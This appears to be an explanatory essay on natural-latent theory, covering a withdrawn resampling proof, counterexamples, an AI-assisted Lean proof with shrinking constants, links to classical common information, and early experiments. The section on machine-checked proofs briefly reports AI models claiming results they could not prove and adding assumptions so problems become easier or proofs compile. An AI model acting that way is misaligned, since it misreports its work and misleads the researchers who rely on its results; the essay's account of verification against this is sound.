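On 21 April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that a stochastic natural latent with error ε always implies a deterministic one with error of roughly ε. They would accept 2ε or 3ε, but the bound had to hold for large errors as well as small ones. On 6 May they offered another $500 for a stronger conjecture, about the existence of a largest redundant latent.

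They closed the first bounty themselves on 22 August, when *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof with a constant of 9. The theorem had held them up for about four months, and they expected it to be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents".

1. Start with a stochastic latent Λ. Replace it with Λ′, a fresh value drawn from the distribution of Λ given X2 alone. Since Λ′ depends only on X2, I(Λ′; X1 | X2) is exactly zero.
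2. Show that this replacement raises the other two errors by only a small factor.
3. Among latents that are at least as good as Λ′ on every error, take one that nobody can improve on one error without making another worse.
4. Show that if two values of this latent can both occur with the same observation, they lead to the same predictions. Merge all such values, which costs nothing. One observable now fixes the latent exactly.

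A reader described a case in which the temperature determines both whether a mirror fogs and whether someone gets goose bumps. If the two happen at about the same temperatures, the temperature is a stochastic natural latent, though neither sign shows its exact value. The reply was that the merging step would probably leave just two values, one for temperatures at which the mirror fogs and one for the rest.

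Step 2 relied on a theorem from a companion post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Wentworth's 2022 theory of redundant information also used resampling, which means redrawing a variable, but here the latent is redrawn instead of the observables, and only once.

### The faulty step

The companion theorem concerned the redundancy errors. Under the theorem, if I(Λ; X1 | X2) and I(Λ; X2 | X1) are both at most ε, then I(Λ′; X2 | X1) is at most 9ε. Intuitively, if X1 and X2 contain nearly the same information about Λ, drawing a new value from X2 should hardly change how Λ relates to X1.

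The proof first replaced Λ with a variable that equals Λ with some small probability and otherwise takes a blank value, which reveals nothing. This multiplies every error by that probability. Any counterexample could therefore be turned into one with tiny errors, so the proof only had to rule those out.

For tiny errors, the proof replaced KL divergence with a multiple of the squared Hellinger distance. Hellinger distance is the straight-line distance between the square roots of the probabilities, so it obeys the triangle inequality. Three steps, each at most √ε long in suitable units, connected the two distributions being compared, so the distance between them was at most 3√ε and its square was at most 9ε.

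Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, who were researching natural latents, found the mistake in October 2025. KL divergence is close to its Hellinger approximation only if the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1, and shrinking both by the same factor leaves their ratio unchanged. For example, if a distribution P gives a rare outcome 100 times the probability that Q does, the true divergence is about 2.2 times the approximation, however rare the outcome is. If the ratio is a million, the true divergence is about 6.4 times the approximation, and this factor grows without limit as the ratio increases.

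The theorem was also false. A simpler case than Gillen and Harwood's examples shows why. In it, the pair (X1, X2) is (0, 1) with a tiny probability c, (1, 1) with the same probability, and (0, 0) otherwise. Λ is a copy of X1.

X1 determines Λ, so I(Λ; X2 | X1) is zero. Given X2 alone, Λ is uncertain only when X2 = 1. This happens with probability 2c and leaves exactly 1 bit of uncertainty, so I(Λ; X1 | X2) is 2c bits.

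Redrawing Λ from X2 gives a new value Λ′. When X2 = 1, Λ′ is a fair coin toss, so it disagrees with X1 half the time. Given only that X1 = 0, Λ′ = 1 is very unlikely, but given that X2 = 1 as well, it has probability one half. The new error I(Λ′; X2 | X1) is about (c/2)(log₂(1/c) + 0.44) bits. Unlike the old error, it contains a logarithm that grows as c shrinks.

| Probability c | New error divided by old error |
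|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁰ (about one in a thousand) | 2.6 |
| 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million) | 5.1 |
| 2⁻⁴⁰ (about one in a trillion) | 10.1 |
| 2⁻⁸⁰ | 20.1 |

At one in a trillion, the ratio exceeds 9. The theorem assumed that every combination of values has nonzero probability, but replacing the zeros here with far smaller probabilities barely changes the errors. This case doesn't contradict the conjecture, because the original Λ was already deterministic.

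Counterexamples with nearly all the probability on one outcome are easy to mistake for rounding errors, and both teams made that mistake at first. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their numerical tests and dismissed them. Their published plot suggested a worst factor of about 8, well inside the bound. Gillen spent a day looking for a bug before reconsidering. The pair then switched to arbitrary-precision software, found a ratio above 10, and later constructed a family of cases in which the ratio goes to infinity.

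### What fell and what stood

The resampling theorem and the August proof built on it have been withdrawn. While checking the flaw, Wentworth and Lorell estimated a more than 80% chance that it was fatal for "a pretty big chunk of our theory", but the damage turned out to be smaller.

The September 2025 paper by Wentworth and Lorell came out between the announcement and the discovery of the flaw, but its theorems don't involve redrawing anything. They start from a latent with small H(Λ | X1) and H(Λ | X2), and the four-step proof in the previous section uses only those two quantities and the mediation error. The flaw did remove a reason to think that the paper's strict definition didn't limit where its theorems apply. For the next ten months, it was possible that many real systems had good stochastic latents but no good deterministic ones, in which case the translation theorem would not have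 applied to them.

The repair attempts produced one modest result. Wentworth and Lorell compared the original distribution with the one obtained by redrawing Λ from X1 and then redrawing the result from X2. After some back and forth with a language model, they proved that the divergence between the two is at most the sum of the original redundancy errors. This divergence averages over the original distribution, where the surprising combinations are rare or absent, while the failed theorem averaged over the new distribution, where they turn up. A more general version, for any pattern of dependence between the variables, failed when Lorell tested it numerically.

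On 31 October 2025 Lorell published a partial rescue, which changes the measure of error. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average M = (U + V)/2:

JS(U‖V) = ½ D(U‖M) + ½ D(V‖M).

Neither distribution can exceed twice their average, so no single outcome can add more than 1 bit to the divergence. The square root of the divergence also obeys the triangle inequality, so the three-legged argument is valid. Lorell proved that after redrawing the latent from one observable, one redundancy error is zero and each of the other two errors is at most five times the sum of the three original errors. In the example above, the new redundancy error is about 0.9 times the old one, however small c is.

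This counts as a repair only if Jensen–Shannon divergence is the right way to measure error. Nearly all the earlier theorems use KL divergence, and Lorell was not sure about switching. Using Jensen–Shannon divergence needs some justification beyond the fact that it makes this proof work.

### A pair of bits

Gillen and Harwood then looked for a proof or a counterexample. In January 2026, they reported in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they had found neither, but had good numerical evidence for the conjecture.

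The simplest case is a pair of bits. X is a fair coin toss, and Y is X flipped with probability q. (The gear's two sensors are such a pair, with q = 0.18.) Let h(q) be the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. Two crude deterministic latents are always available:

- **A constant.** Its only error is in mediation, and equals everything X and Y share, which is 1 − h(q) bits.
- **A copy of X.** Its only error is the uncertainty that Y leaves about X, which is h(q) bits.

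| q | Cost of the constant (bits) | Cost of the copy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The copy is better when the bits nearly always agree, and the constant when they are nearly unrelated. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* notes that the best deterministic latent a numerical search could find closely followed the better of the two.

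The hardest case is in the middle, around q = 0.11, where both have a total error of half a bit. A stochastic latent does better there. Let Λ be a bit that matches X and Y 95% of the time when they agree, and is a fair coin toss when they don't. Its mediation error is 0.07 bits and its redundancy errors are 0.10 bits each, for a total of 0.275 bits. The best deterministic latent therefore has about 1.82 times the total error.

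That is the worst ratio Gillen and Harwood found for sums of errors. They came close to proving it for fair bits. They derived a formula for the best stochastic latent and showed that no small change improves it, but they didn't prove that no other latent is better. Varying the chance of heads for each bit didn't give a higher ratio. When they let X and Y take three values each, the largest ratios clustered around 1.79, apart from a few caused by optimiser failures. They called this "moderately strong evidence".

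The pair of bits suggests a general strategy. For any X and Y, the cheapest of the three crude latents (a constant, a copy of X and a copy of Y) costs

min[ I(X; Y), H(X | Y), H(Y | X) ].

If every stochastic latent had an error of at least some fixed fraction of this amount, the conjecture would follow. But a commenter on the January post pointed out that no such fraction exists. Let X and Y each be a string of 2k random bits, with the first k bits the same in both and the rest independent. The shared half is an exact natural latent, both stochastic and deterministic, so its error is zero. Yet I(X; Y), H(X | Y) and H(Y | X) are all k bits, so each crude latent has an error of k bits, because a constant leaves out the shared bits and a copy of X or Y includes the independent ones. A proof therefore has to identify the shared part, which may not be cleanly separated from the rest.

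The question in the May 2025 bounty was whether, for every X1 and X2, there is a nearly deterministic latent that is itself redundant and contains almost all the information in every other redundant latent. A commenter proposed a counterexample made of many independent noisy pairs of bits with a small q. A copy of one bit from any pair is redundant to within h(q). The latent described in the bounty would have to contain nearly all of these bits at once, so its own error should grow with the number of pairs.

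The commenter left open whether another latent could avoid this growth. None can, because the pairs are independent, so a latent's redundancy error over all the pairs is at least the sum of its errors on the separate pairs, and each of those has a fixed minimum above zero. The conjecture behind the second bounty, which would have implied the one behind the first, therefore fails for any fixed multiple of the allowed error.

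### The Lean proof

Gillen and Harwood guessed in January 2026 that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem in the next year or two. Seven months later, on 11 August 2026, Lorell announced a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. He had spent about a month trying different ways of getting AI models to state and prove the result.

The theorem concerns sums of errors. For any X1 and X2 with finitely many values, there is a function Γ of the pair such that, for every latent Λ,

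I(X1; X2 | Γ) + H(Γ | X1) + H(Γ | X2) ≤ C · [ I(X1; X2 | Λ) + I(Λ; X2 | X1) + I(Λ; X1 | X2) ],

with C = 1771. The constant is the same however many values the observables can take. The same Γ also works for every Λ, which is stronger than the bounty required.

A constant of 1771 is much larger than the 2 or 3 that Wentworth and Lorell had asked for. If a stochastic latent's errors add up to 0.001 bits, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent whose errors add up to at most 1.8 bits, a bound too loose to be useful for most purposes. Lorell expected the true constant to be closer to 2, since he repeatedly got 1.838 in his tests.

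Other forum users, many of them also working with AI models, quickly brought the constant down to 698, then 517, then 96. A later version, rewritten as a single proof combining several people's work, gives a constant below 7. It comes with a "blueprint" that guides human readers through the proof's structure. With that constant, stochastic errors of 0.001 bits guarantee deterministic errors of at most 0.007 bits. By the theorem about mediators in the previous section, the original stochastic latent also determines the new one, Γ, to within 0.008 bits, so Γ contains almost no information that the original lacked.

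New lower bounds on C showed that the early numerical searches had missed the worst cases. One participant proved that C must be at least 1.948, and another raised this to 1.96. An example with thirty points arranged in a circle then raised the bound above 2. This last bound has a computer proof that uses exact fractions and interval arithmetic, but it has not been proved in Lean. The best possible constant therefore lies between 2 and 7. In the binary case a factor of 2 is enough, and that result has both a Lean proof and one written out on paper.

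Another participant, working mainly with GPT-5.6, extended the theorem to any number of observables, with a bound that depends on the number. The first version turned out to cover only weak redundancy, where any one observable can be dropped, but the intended result was for strong redundancy, where any one observable is enough. An update covers both forms and everything between them.

The same participant disliked adding the errors together, and wanted Γ to have a mediation error no larger than that of Λ, with only the redundancy errors growing by a constant factor. This version is false. Another commenter posted a counterexample by Claude Opus 5, which uses the same pair of bits and a Λ that reveals X with a small probability λ and is otherwise blank. The mediation error of Λ is (1 − λ)(1 − h(q)), just below that of a constant, so Γ cannot be constant. Any other deterministic latent has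 redundancy errors of at least h(q), while those of Λ add up to only λh(q). The redundancy errors therefore grow by a factor of at least 1/λ, which is 100 when λ = 0.01 and has no upper limit as λ shrinks.

The counterexample fails if Γ may have even slightly more mediation error than Λ, since a constant is then allowed again for small enough λ. The reason is that a stochastic latent can mix two strategies randomly, while a deterministic one must use only one. Adding the errors together allows for that difference.

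### What a machine-checked proof adds

Lorell did not write the first proof out in ordinary mathematics, joking that it was "not suitable for even impolite human company". He also had not studied closely how it worked, which he called both a drawback and a selling point of using Lean.

Trusting such a proof requires trusting Lean's kernel, the small program that checks the steps, and confirming that the formal statement means what it should. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish this task from the much harder one of translating a whole mathematical text faithfully. They warn that when an AI turns an informal proof into a Lean proof of the same theorem, the informal proof may still be wrong, because the AI can change the argument to make it compile. Here nobody was using Lean to defend an informal argument. The August 2025 proof remains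 broken, and the new theorem does not restore the claim about redrawing a latent.

The statement has been checked unusually well. One reader went through the definitions and found them correct. Another, who had formalised the same conjecture by hand before Lorell's announcement, connected Lorell's files to that version with a little extra code. This reader also ran the result through a checker designed to resist deliberate tricks, and so did not have to trust any AI output. The precaution was reasonable, because the reader had seen models add assumptions that made a problem easier. The mix-up between weak and strong redundancy shows how a valid proof can still prove something other than the intended claim.

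AI models had also confidently claimed results they could not prove. One participant spent about two weeks prompting Claude Fable, which announced a similar result with a large constant. When asked to formalise it, the model found and fixed flaws dozens of times over the following week and always seemed a few sessions from finishing, until the participant gave up. Formal verification is a real gain for a field that had lost an important proof to one bad approximation, because it doesn't rely on a person patiently checking each step.

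One commenter asked why such a simple conjecture had no simple proof, and suggested that either some intermediate theory was missing or the conjecture was unnatural. Lorell didn't know, and hoped that a shorter proof would help explain it. Another participant thought the size of the constant was a clue. If the true value is about 2, a proof that gives 500 probably has little to do with the structure of the problem, while a nearly tight proof would have to follow that structure closely. On that view, the proof with a constant below 7 is more worth studying than the first. Lorell also wanted a constructive proof, which would show how to build Γ. Without one, someone who finds a stochastic latent in a dataset knows that a deterministic one exists but still has to search for it.

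The participants disagreed about how much the result matters. In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell treated it as the foundation for their future work. A year later, the participant who extended it to many observables had used a great many tokens on the problem, but did not think it "particularly important for the broader natural abstractions agenda" compared with much else. The second view fits the record better, because the translation theorem stood without the conjecture for almost a year and the conjecture's proof doesn't make the agents' encodings any easier to read. In practice, the proof mainly lets researchers look for the kind of latent that is easier to find and still use the other kind's guarantee.

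## How much of the mathematics was already known

Information theorists were asking what two correlated variables have in common about fifty years before the translation theorem. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (Yu and Tan, 2022) introduces the question with two sets of pictures, one of aeroplanes and one of unicorns, all against a blue sky. The two sets share the sky, so their common information should be the number of bits needed to describe it. The field has two standard answers for pairs whose shared part is harder to separate from the rest.

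### Two kinds of common information

- **Gács–Körner common information** (1973) is the entropy of the largest variable that one person can compute from X1 alone and another from X2 alone, with both always getting the same value. Yu and Tan call this variable the common part, U.
- **Wyner common information** (1975) is the smallest value of I(Λ; X1, X2) for any latent Λ that makes X1 and X2 independent. It is the least information that an exact mediator can carry about the observables.

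Suppose two people each hold one of two long, correlated records and want to extract the same random bits from them without communicating. The Gács–Körner quantity is the number of bits they can extract per entry. Wyner's quantity is the number of shared random bits per entry that two separate machines would need to generate such records.

The mutual information always lies between the Gács–Körner and Wyner common information: C_GK ≤ I(X1; X2) ≤ C_W. Yu and Tan prove that all three are equal if and only if the common part is a mediator.

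1. Since U is a function of each observable, I(X1; X2) = H(U) + I(X1; X2 | U). The first inequality is therefore an equality exactly when U mediates.
2. For any mediator Λ, I(Λ; X1, X2) ≥ I(Λ; X1) ≥ I(X1; X2). If the two ends are equal, X2 adds nothing about Λ for someone who knows X1. By symmetry, X1 adds nothing for someone who knows X2.
3. By a result called the double Markov lemma, a latent of this kind can carry information about the observables only through U. Wyner's mediator then carries at most H(U) bits, so all three quantities are equal.

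A common part that mediates is an exact natural latent. Conversely, an exact natural latent is the largest redundant variable, so it must be the common part. An exact natural latent therefore exists if and only if the Gács–Körner and Wyner quantities are equal. In their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell express this condition as independence given the value of a deterministic constraint. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) had already called pairs of variables that meet it "saturable".

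The symmetric binary pair (a fair bit and a copy flipped with probability q) is not saturable. At q = 0.1 the three quantities are far apart:

| Quantity | Formula | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gács–Körner | zero, because every combination of values can occur | 0 |
| Mutual information | 1 − h(0.1) | 0.531 |
| Wyner | 1 + h(0.1) − 2h(0.053) | 0.873 |

For two fair bits that disagree 10% of the time, Wyner's best mediator is a hidden fair bit, and each observable is a copy of it flipped independently with probability 0.053. The gear with two 90% accurate sensors has the same structure, so its speed is the exact mediator that carries the least information about the readings. The readings share 0.32 bits of information, but an exact mediator must carry at least 0.74 bits about them.

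Wyner's mediator resembles the minimal latent of 2022, but "smallest" means different things in the two definitions. Wyner's mediator carries the fewest bits, and such a mediator always exists for variables with finitely many values. A minimal latent must be contained in every other mediator, which is a stronger condition that often can't be met.

### Who noticed the connection

In *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, the originators prove the exact case by sorting the possible pairs of values into separate blocks. This is the Gács–Körner construction, though the post doesn't name it. A commenter called the set-up "a pretty straightforward generalization of Gacs-Korner common information" and was therefore pessimistic about solving the approximate problem.

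A series of forum posts in 2026 worked out the connection to both quantities. Its opening post, *Introduction Gaussian Natural Latents*, says that information theory had characterised the natural latent conditions exactly "50 years ago". The author believed, however, that nobody had previously linked the trade-off between the two kinds of error to Wyner's quantity. The link is an identity in *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, which holds for any latent and any distribution:

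I(Λ; X2 | X1) + I(Λ; X1 | X2) = I(Λ; X1, X2) − I(X1; X2) + I(X1; X2 | Λ).

The left side is the total redundancy error in the stochastic sense, and the last term is the mediation error. For an exact mediator the last term is zero, so the total redundancy error is at least C_W − I(X1; X2). For the binary pair at q = 0.1, this lower bound is 0.873 − 0.531 = 0.342 bits.

Cryptographers already knew this special case. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) quotes a lemma from earlier work: Wyner's quantity exceeds the mutual information by at most δ if and only if some exact mediator has a total redundancy error of at most δ. This is a theorem about approximate natural latents, although the lemma doesn't use that term or mention agents or concepts.

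If the mediator may be inexact, the best trade-off comes from a relaxed version of Wyner's problem, in which the observables may still share up to a given number of bits once the latent is known. Yu and Tan mention this version in connection with caching, which stores data close to its users. Erixhen Sula and Michael Gastpar had solved it for Gaussian pairs, and the forum post gets its error floors for natural latents by substituting their formula into the identity. *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (2019) notes that even Wyner's original problem has explicit formulas for only a small number of special cases.

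### Sufficient statistics and causal states

The Telephone theorem assigns to each message Mn the distribution P(M0 | Mn), where M0 is the original message. This function is a minimal sufficient statistic, which means that it keeps everything Mn reveals about M0 and can be computed from any other summary that does the same. Statisticians have used sufficient statistics since the 1920s. *Natural Abstractions* explicitly describes the theorem's abstractions as limits of minimal sufficient statistics along a Markov chain.

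The part of the theorem about exact constraints is also an instance of the double Markov lemma. When a step loses no information about M0, the messages before and after it carry that information only through their common part. This explains the theorem's loophole for repeatedly copied lengths of string. Noise leaves successive rounds with no common part, so the lemma doesn't cover the information that survives in their averages.

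Computational mechanics, which the physicist James Crutchfield and colleagues developed from the late 1980s, applies the same kind of grouping to sequences in time. Two pasts belong to the same *causal state* if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. For example, a device that never prints two 0s in a row and otherwise prints 0 or 1 at random has infinitely many possible pasts but only two causal states, because only the last symbol affects the probabilities of what comes next. The causal states are the minimal sufficient statistic of the past for predicting the future.

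The Telephone theorem groups messages by what they imply about the source, in the same way that computational mechanics groups histories by what they imply about the future. The theorem uses this construction for a different purpose, to describe what information about the source is left after very many steps. *Natural Abstractions* surveys related work in several fields but doesn't mention computational mechanics.

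### Resampling

Wentworth acknowledged from the start that resampling was a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. It differs from standard Gibbs sampling only in picking the next variable at random instead of in a fixed order.

For two variables with finitely many values, Wentworth's 2022 definition of redundant information also matches older work exactly. Yu and Tan describe a chain that redraws X2 from X1, then X1 from X2, and so on. The chain always stays in the block of possible pairs where it started, and eventually the block label is the only information left about the starting pair. The amount of information in that label is the Gács–Körner common information. Gács and Körner had this decomposition in 1973, and Wentworth's definition goes beyond it only for larger systems.

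### The information bottleneck and partial information decomposition

The *information bottleneck*, from 1999, compresses one variable while keeping what it reveals about another. It looks for a summary T, computed from X1 alone, that minimises

I(X1; T) − β · I(T; X2),

where β sets how much predictive information is worth. The reviewers thought a variant that minimises the entropy of T was close in motivation to Wentworth's redundant information.

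Minimal latents have a similar aim to the bottleneck but treat the observables symmetrically. If β is large enough, the bottleneck keeps everything in X1 that helps to predict X2. For the binary pair, this is a full copy of X1, which carries 1 bit. The copy is an exact mediator, but it carries more information than Wyner's hidden bit, which carries 0.873 bits and cannot be computed from X1 alone. Where an exact natural latent exists, the bottleneck's complete summary, Wyner's mediator and the common part are all the same variable up to relabelling.

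*Partial information decomposition* seems even more closely related, since one of its components is called redundancy. It splits the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts: what both sources contain, what only the first contains, what only the second contains, and what is available only from the two together. For example, if the target is 1 when two coin tosses differ and 0 when they match, neither toss alone provides any information about the target, so all the information is of the last kind.

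Researchers listed properties that a measure of redundancy should have, then proved that no measure can have them all. Many rival definitions followed. Wentworth told the reviewers that he didn't find the approach useful, because it deals with small systems. He expected that a definition with the properties he wanted would exist only in the limit of many variables.

That reason is now weak, because the translation theorem needs only two observables. A better reason to keep the subjects apart is that a decomposition has to assign a number of bits to redundancy in every system, while a natural latent is an actual variable, and a system may not have a good one. When a commenter on the bounty post raised an impossibility result about redundant information, the reply made a similar point, that the variable in the bounty had to contain only what other redundant *variables* contain, not all redundant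 information in whatever sense.

### Identifiability

The translation theorem compares two agents' latents, regardless of whether either is correct. *Identifiability theory*, a branch of statistics and machine learning, assumes a world with true latents and studies when a trained model must recover them. Many different sets of latents can produce the same data, so recovery is not guaranteed in general, and proving it requires assumptions about both the world and the learner. The 2023 reviewers pointed to the neighbouring field of disentangled representation learning, which tries to separate such latents in practice, and said that it shared many tools and motivations with Wentworth's work.

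In May 2026, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved a result of this kind for LeJEPA, a method that trains a network on pairs of related inputs, such as two nearby frames of a video. The true latents z might be positions, colours or lighting. The network sees only g(z), where g is an unknown and possibly very complicated function. The theorem makes these assumptions:

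- The n latents are independent and follow the standard bell curve.
- Between the two views, each latent changes to z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η, where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ is between 0 and 1.
- Training makes the network's outputs for the two views as close as possible, while keeping the outputs distributed as n independent bell curves. The second requirement stops the network from giving every input the same output.

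Under these assumptions, the average squared distance between the two outputs is at least 2(1 − ρ)n. The network reaches this minimum only if its output is Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection.

The best features are purely linear in z because any nonlinearity makes the two views match less well. Each output feature is the sum of a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, and the part of degree d has a correlation of ρᵈ between the views. If ρ = 0.9, the correlation is 0.9 for the linear part, 0.81 for the quadratic part and 0.73 for the cubic part.

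The guarantee also holds approximately when training is imperfect. If the distance exceeds its minimum by δ and the outputs have the right covariance, the average squared error in recovering the latents is at most D + D², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). For ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.018, this bound is 0.11. The proofs have been checked in Lean, apart from some standard background lemmas. In simulations with up to 1,024 latents, a linear map of the network's output accounted for more than 99.9% of the latents' variance.

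| | Translation theorem | LeJEPA theorem |
|---|---|---|
| The world | Two observables that have a natural latent | True latents that are independent and Gaussian |
| The learners | Any agents that make the same predictions and whose latents mediate | Networks that reach the optimum of one training objective, with as many outputs as there are latents |
| The guarantee | One agent's latent is some function of the other's | The network's output is a rotation or reflection of the true latents |

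The LeJEPA theorem resolves the reviewers' objection about encodings, within its narrow setting. Two networks that satisfy its conditions can differ only by a rotation or reflection, which is easy to work out from a modest number of shared examples. But the assumptions are demanding, and Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds with independent latents and additive noise, a linear match is guaranteed only if the latents are Gaussian.

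The two theorems also guarantee agreement on different concepts. Each latent in the LeJEPA world forms a Gaussian pair with its value in the other view, and such a pair has no exact natural latent. At ρ = 0.9, any exact mediator has a redundancy error of at least 0.46 bits in one view or the other. The networks converge on z anyway, because they share a training objective. The translation theorem has to hold for every mediator Bob might use. A guarantee that covers arbitrary minds therefore requires natural latents, but minds that learn in the same way can agree without them.

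### What is new

The exact theory restates known mathematics. An exact natural latent exists under the same condition that makes the two common informations coincide. The exact step from a stochastic latent to a deterministic one is the double Markov lemma, an exercise in a standard textbook by Imre Csiszár and Körner. Wentworth and Lorell called this exact case "easy", and when they introduced natural latents in 2023, they said the major missing piece had been the handling of approximation.

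Earlier papers had already tried to approximate common information. *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2022) relaxed the Gács–Körner definition so that it can be estimated from samples, and used it to separate what two data sources share from what is unique to each. *Sifting Common Information from Many Variables* (Ver Steeg, Gao and colleagues, 2016) looked for a practical substitute for Wyner's quantity when there are many variables, because computing it directly seemed intractable. These methods are for finding shared structure in data, but they don't guarantee that another agent's model will contain the same structure.

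Under the classical inequality, any mediator carries at least as many bits as the common part. The translation theorem mainly adds a guarantee that the mediator also determines the redundant variable, at least approximately, even when the mediator belongs to someone else's model. The proof takes a few lines of standard algebra, and an information theorist could probably have supplied it if asked. The contribution is mostly in posing the question, which is respectable but smaller than a new mathematical theory.

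There is a much stronger case that the approximate stochastic-to-deterministic theorem of August 2026 is new mathematics. Gács–Körner common information is discontinuous, since a trace of noise can reduce it to zero, so one can't get the approximate theorem by slightly loosening the exact one. There is an older approximate result by Csiszár and Prakash Narayan, which Yu and Tan include: if two people compute values from their own observations and nearly always agree, the values are nearly a function of the exact common part. However, the closeness of that approximation depends on the distribution. For a binary pair with 1% noise, two people who report their own bits agree 99% of the time, even though the common part is a constant and carries no information about the bits.

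The 2026 theorem covers that pair and every other pair with finitely many values, using the same constant for all of them. It is the most original mathematics to come out of the work on natural latents.

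## Tests that were planned, tests that were run, and what would count against the hypothesis

None of this mathematics shows which real systems have natural latents, or whether those latents match the concepts that people use. Wentworth has always described the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim, and the April 2021 post that split it into three parts, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, proposed a kind of experiment for each part:

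- **Abstractability.** Simulate something realistic in fairly low-level detail, and see whether the information relevant far away fits into a small summary.
- **Human-compatibility.** Run the same kind of simulation, and see whether the summary consists of things that people recognise.
- **Convergence.** Train a predictor or agent in a simulated world whose abstractions are already known, and look for those abstractions inside it.

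The first two experiments need a program that can compute abstractions from a simulation. The convergence experiment also needs a way to check whether a trained system has learned a particular abstraction. Wentworth's "holy grail" was a tool that would find the abstractions in any environment from a broad class and write them out in a standard form, "like a thermometer for abstractions". The ultimate test would be to apply it to the real world and see whether it identified trees and cars as abstractions.

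Wentworth planned to work on the hypothesis for at least six months, with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. His post doesn't specify what would count as success or failure, and a reader who later reviewed it asked about this.

### A network of 50,000 variables

*Computing Natural Abstractions*, published nine days after the announcement, reports the best documented experiment. Wentworth built an artificial network of about 50,000 variables on a plane, linking only neighbours. Each variable was a weighted sum of the variables that fed into it, plus independent Gaussian noise. The network can be pictured as a solid object in a warm room, whose small chunks pull on each other and jiggle with heat.

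Wentworth picked two neighbourhoods far apart, with 109 and 129 variables, and calculated a table of how strongly each variable in one varied with each variable in the other. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix operation, splits this table into separate channels and gives the strength of each. The summary needs one variable for each channel with a strength above zero. Wentworth then compared the first neighbourhood with a third.

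| Channel | Strength, neighbourhoods 1 and 2 | Strength, neighbourhoods 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 599,000 | 750 billion |
| 2 | 122 | 59 billion |
| 3 | 0.19 | 250 million |
| 4 | 0.001 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 15 |

The fourth and later channels are more than a hundred million times weaker than the first, and Wentworth attributed their strengths to rounding error. About three numbers, and at most eight, were therefore enough to summarise everything in one neighbourhood that was relevant to another. The summary also hardly depended on which distant neighbourhood he chose. The two strongest channels gave nearly the same two summary variables in neighbourhood 1 for both choices, with correlations of around 0.996.

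When Wentworth enlarged the neighbourhood, the summary didn't grow with the edge. This suggests that the summary isn't just the variables on the edge, which already separate the inside from everything else. Results were weaker in a different kind of network, where any two variables are only a few links apart. There the summary needed 10 or 12 variables, and the match between summaries was inconsistent.

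The experiment is decent evidence that one kind of toy world abstracts well. Wentworth set the link weights at the boundary between two trivial cases, one where noise erases everything and one where a single pattern takes over the whole system. He argued that a system that abstracts well at that boundary should also do so at other weights. The experiment couldn't test human-compatibility, because people have no everyday concepts for the parts of a random network.

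### Why the plan stalled

Wentworth had hoped to handle more complicated systems by treating them as roughly linear within small regions. By September 2021 he had dropped this approach, as he explained in a progress report, also called *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*.

The exact sum over everything that could happen between two distant regions is infeasible to compute for most systems. With only 100 two-valued variables in between, it has about 10³⁰ terms. In general the problem is #P-complete, which places it in a class of counting problems thought to be harder than NP-complete problems.

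Linear approximations avoid that sum, but they don't work for chaotic systems, which move far from their starting point and eventually return very close to it. An approximation that is valid only near the starting point leaves out the rest of the path, so it can show how fast two nearby paths separate but not which information survives over the whole path. Wentworth thinks chaos is a large part of why abstractions exist, so this limitation ruled the approach out.

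John Wentworth turned to theory, which led to the Telephone theorem and the generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem. In his September report, he wrote that he felt "very close" to the first big milestone, a program that takes in a simulation and returns its abstractions. He hoped for efficient algorithms by the middle of 2022, but at the end of 2022 he wrote that this "basically didn't happen". The next step was to be an algorithm based on the maximum-entropy form of abstractions, but the proof behind that form turned out to be wrong.

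### Digits, the Game of Life and an image editor

Wentworth's 2022 update also mentions two experiments that he had not written up. In one, he and Jeffery Andrade each tried to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. It would have been a good test of human-compatibility, because the game has many patterns that people recognise and name, such as the "glider" that moves across the grid. The attempts "basically did not work". Without a description of the method, readers can't tell whether the failure was due to the algorithm or is evidence against the hypothesis.

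The other experiment looked for "local" natural abstractions in a network that generates images, and worked "quite well". Wentworth later said that this was a small network trained on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, so it was probably one of the "relatively-simple checks on MNIST nets" that he dated to the summer of 2022. Those checks concerned information at a distance, not redundancy or minimal latents. He gave no design, measure or numbers for any of them.

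The largest practical attempt came after natural latents had given the theory a way to handle approximation. In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months on an image editor meant to find natural latents inside a standard image-generating network and let users change them. If natural latents match human concepts, an edit should feel like changing a thing in the picture, such as moving one person's head. They tried the easiest and crudest method at every step, hoping that even a failure would teach them something. The editor did not work very well, they learned little from it, and they came to regard the project as "a pretty major mistake".

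Asked how this fit with the earlier success, Wentworth said the two experiments had worked about equally well. In 2022 he was satisfied if an edit moved anything in any natural way, but by 2024 he wanted to move a particular head. The same degree of success therefore counted as "quite well" in 2022 and as a failure later, a common problem when no threshold is set beforehand.

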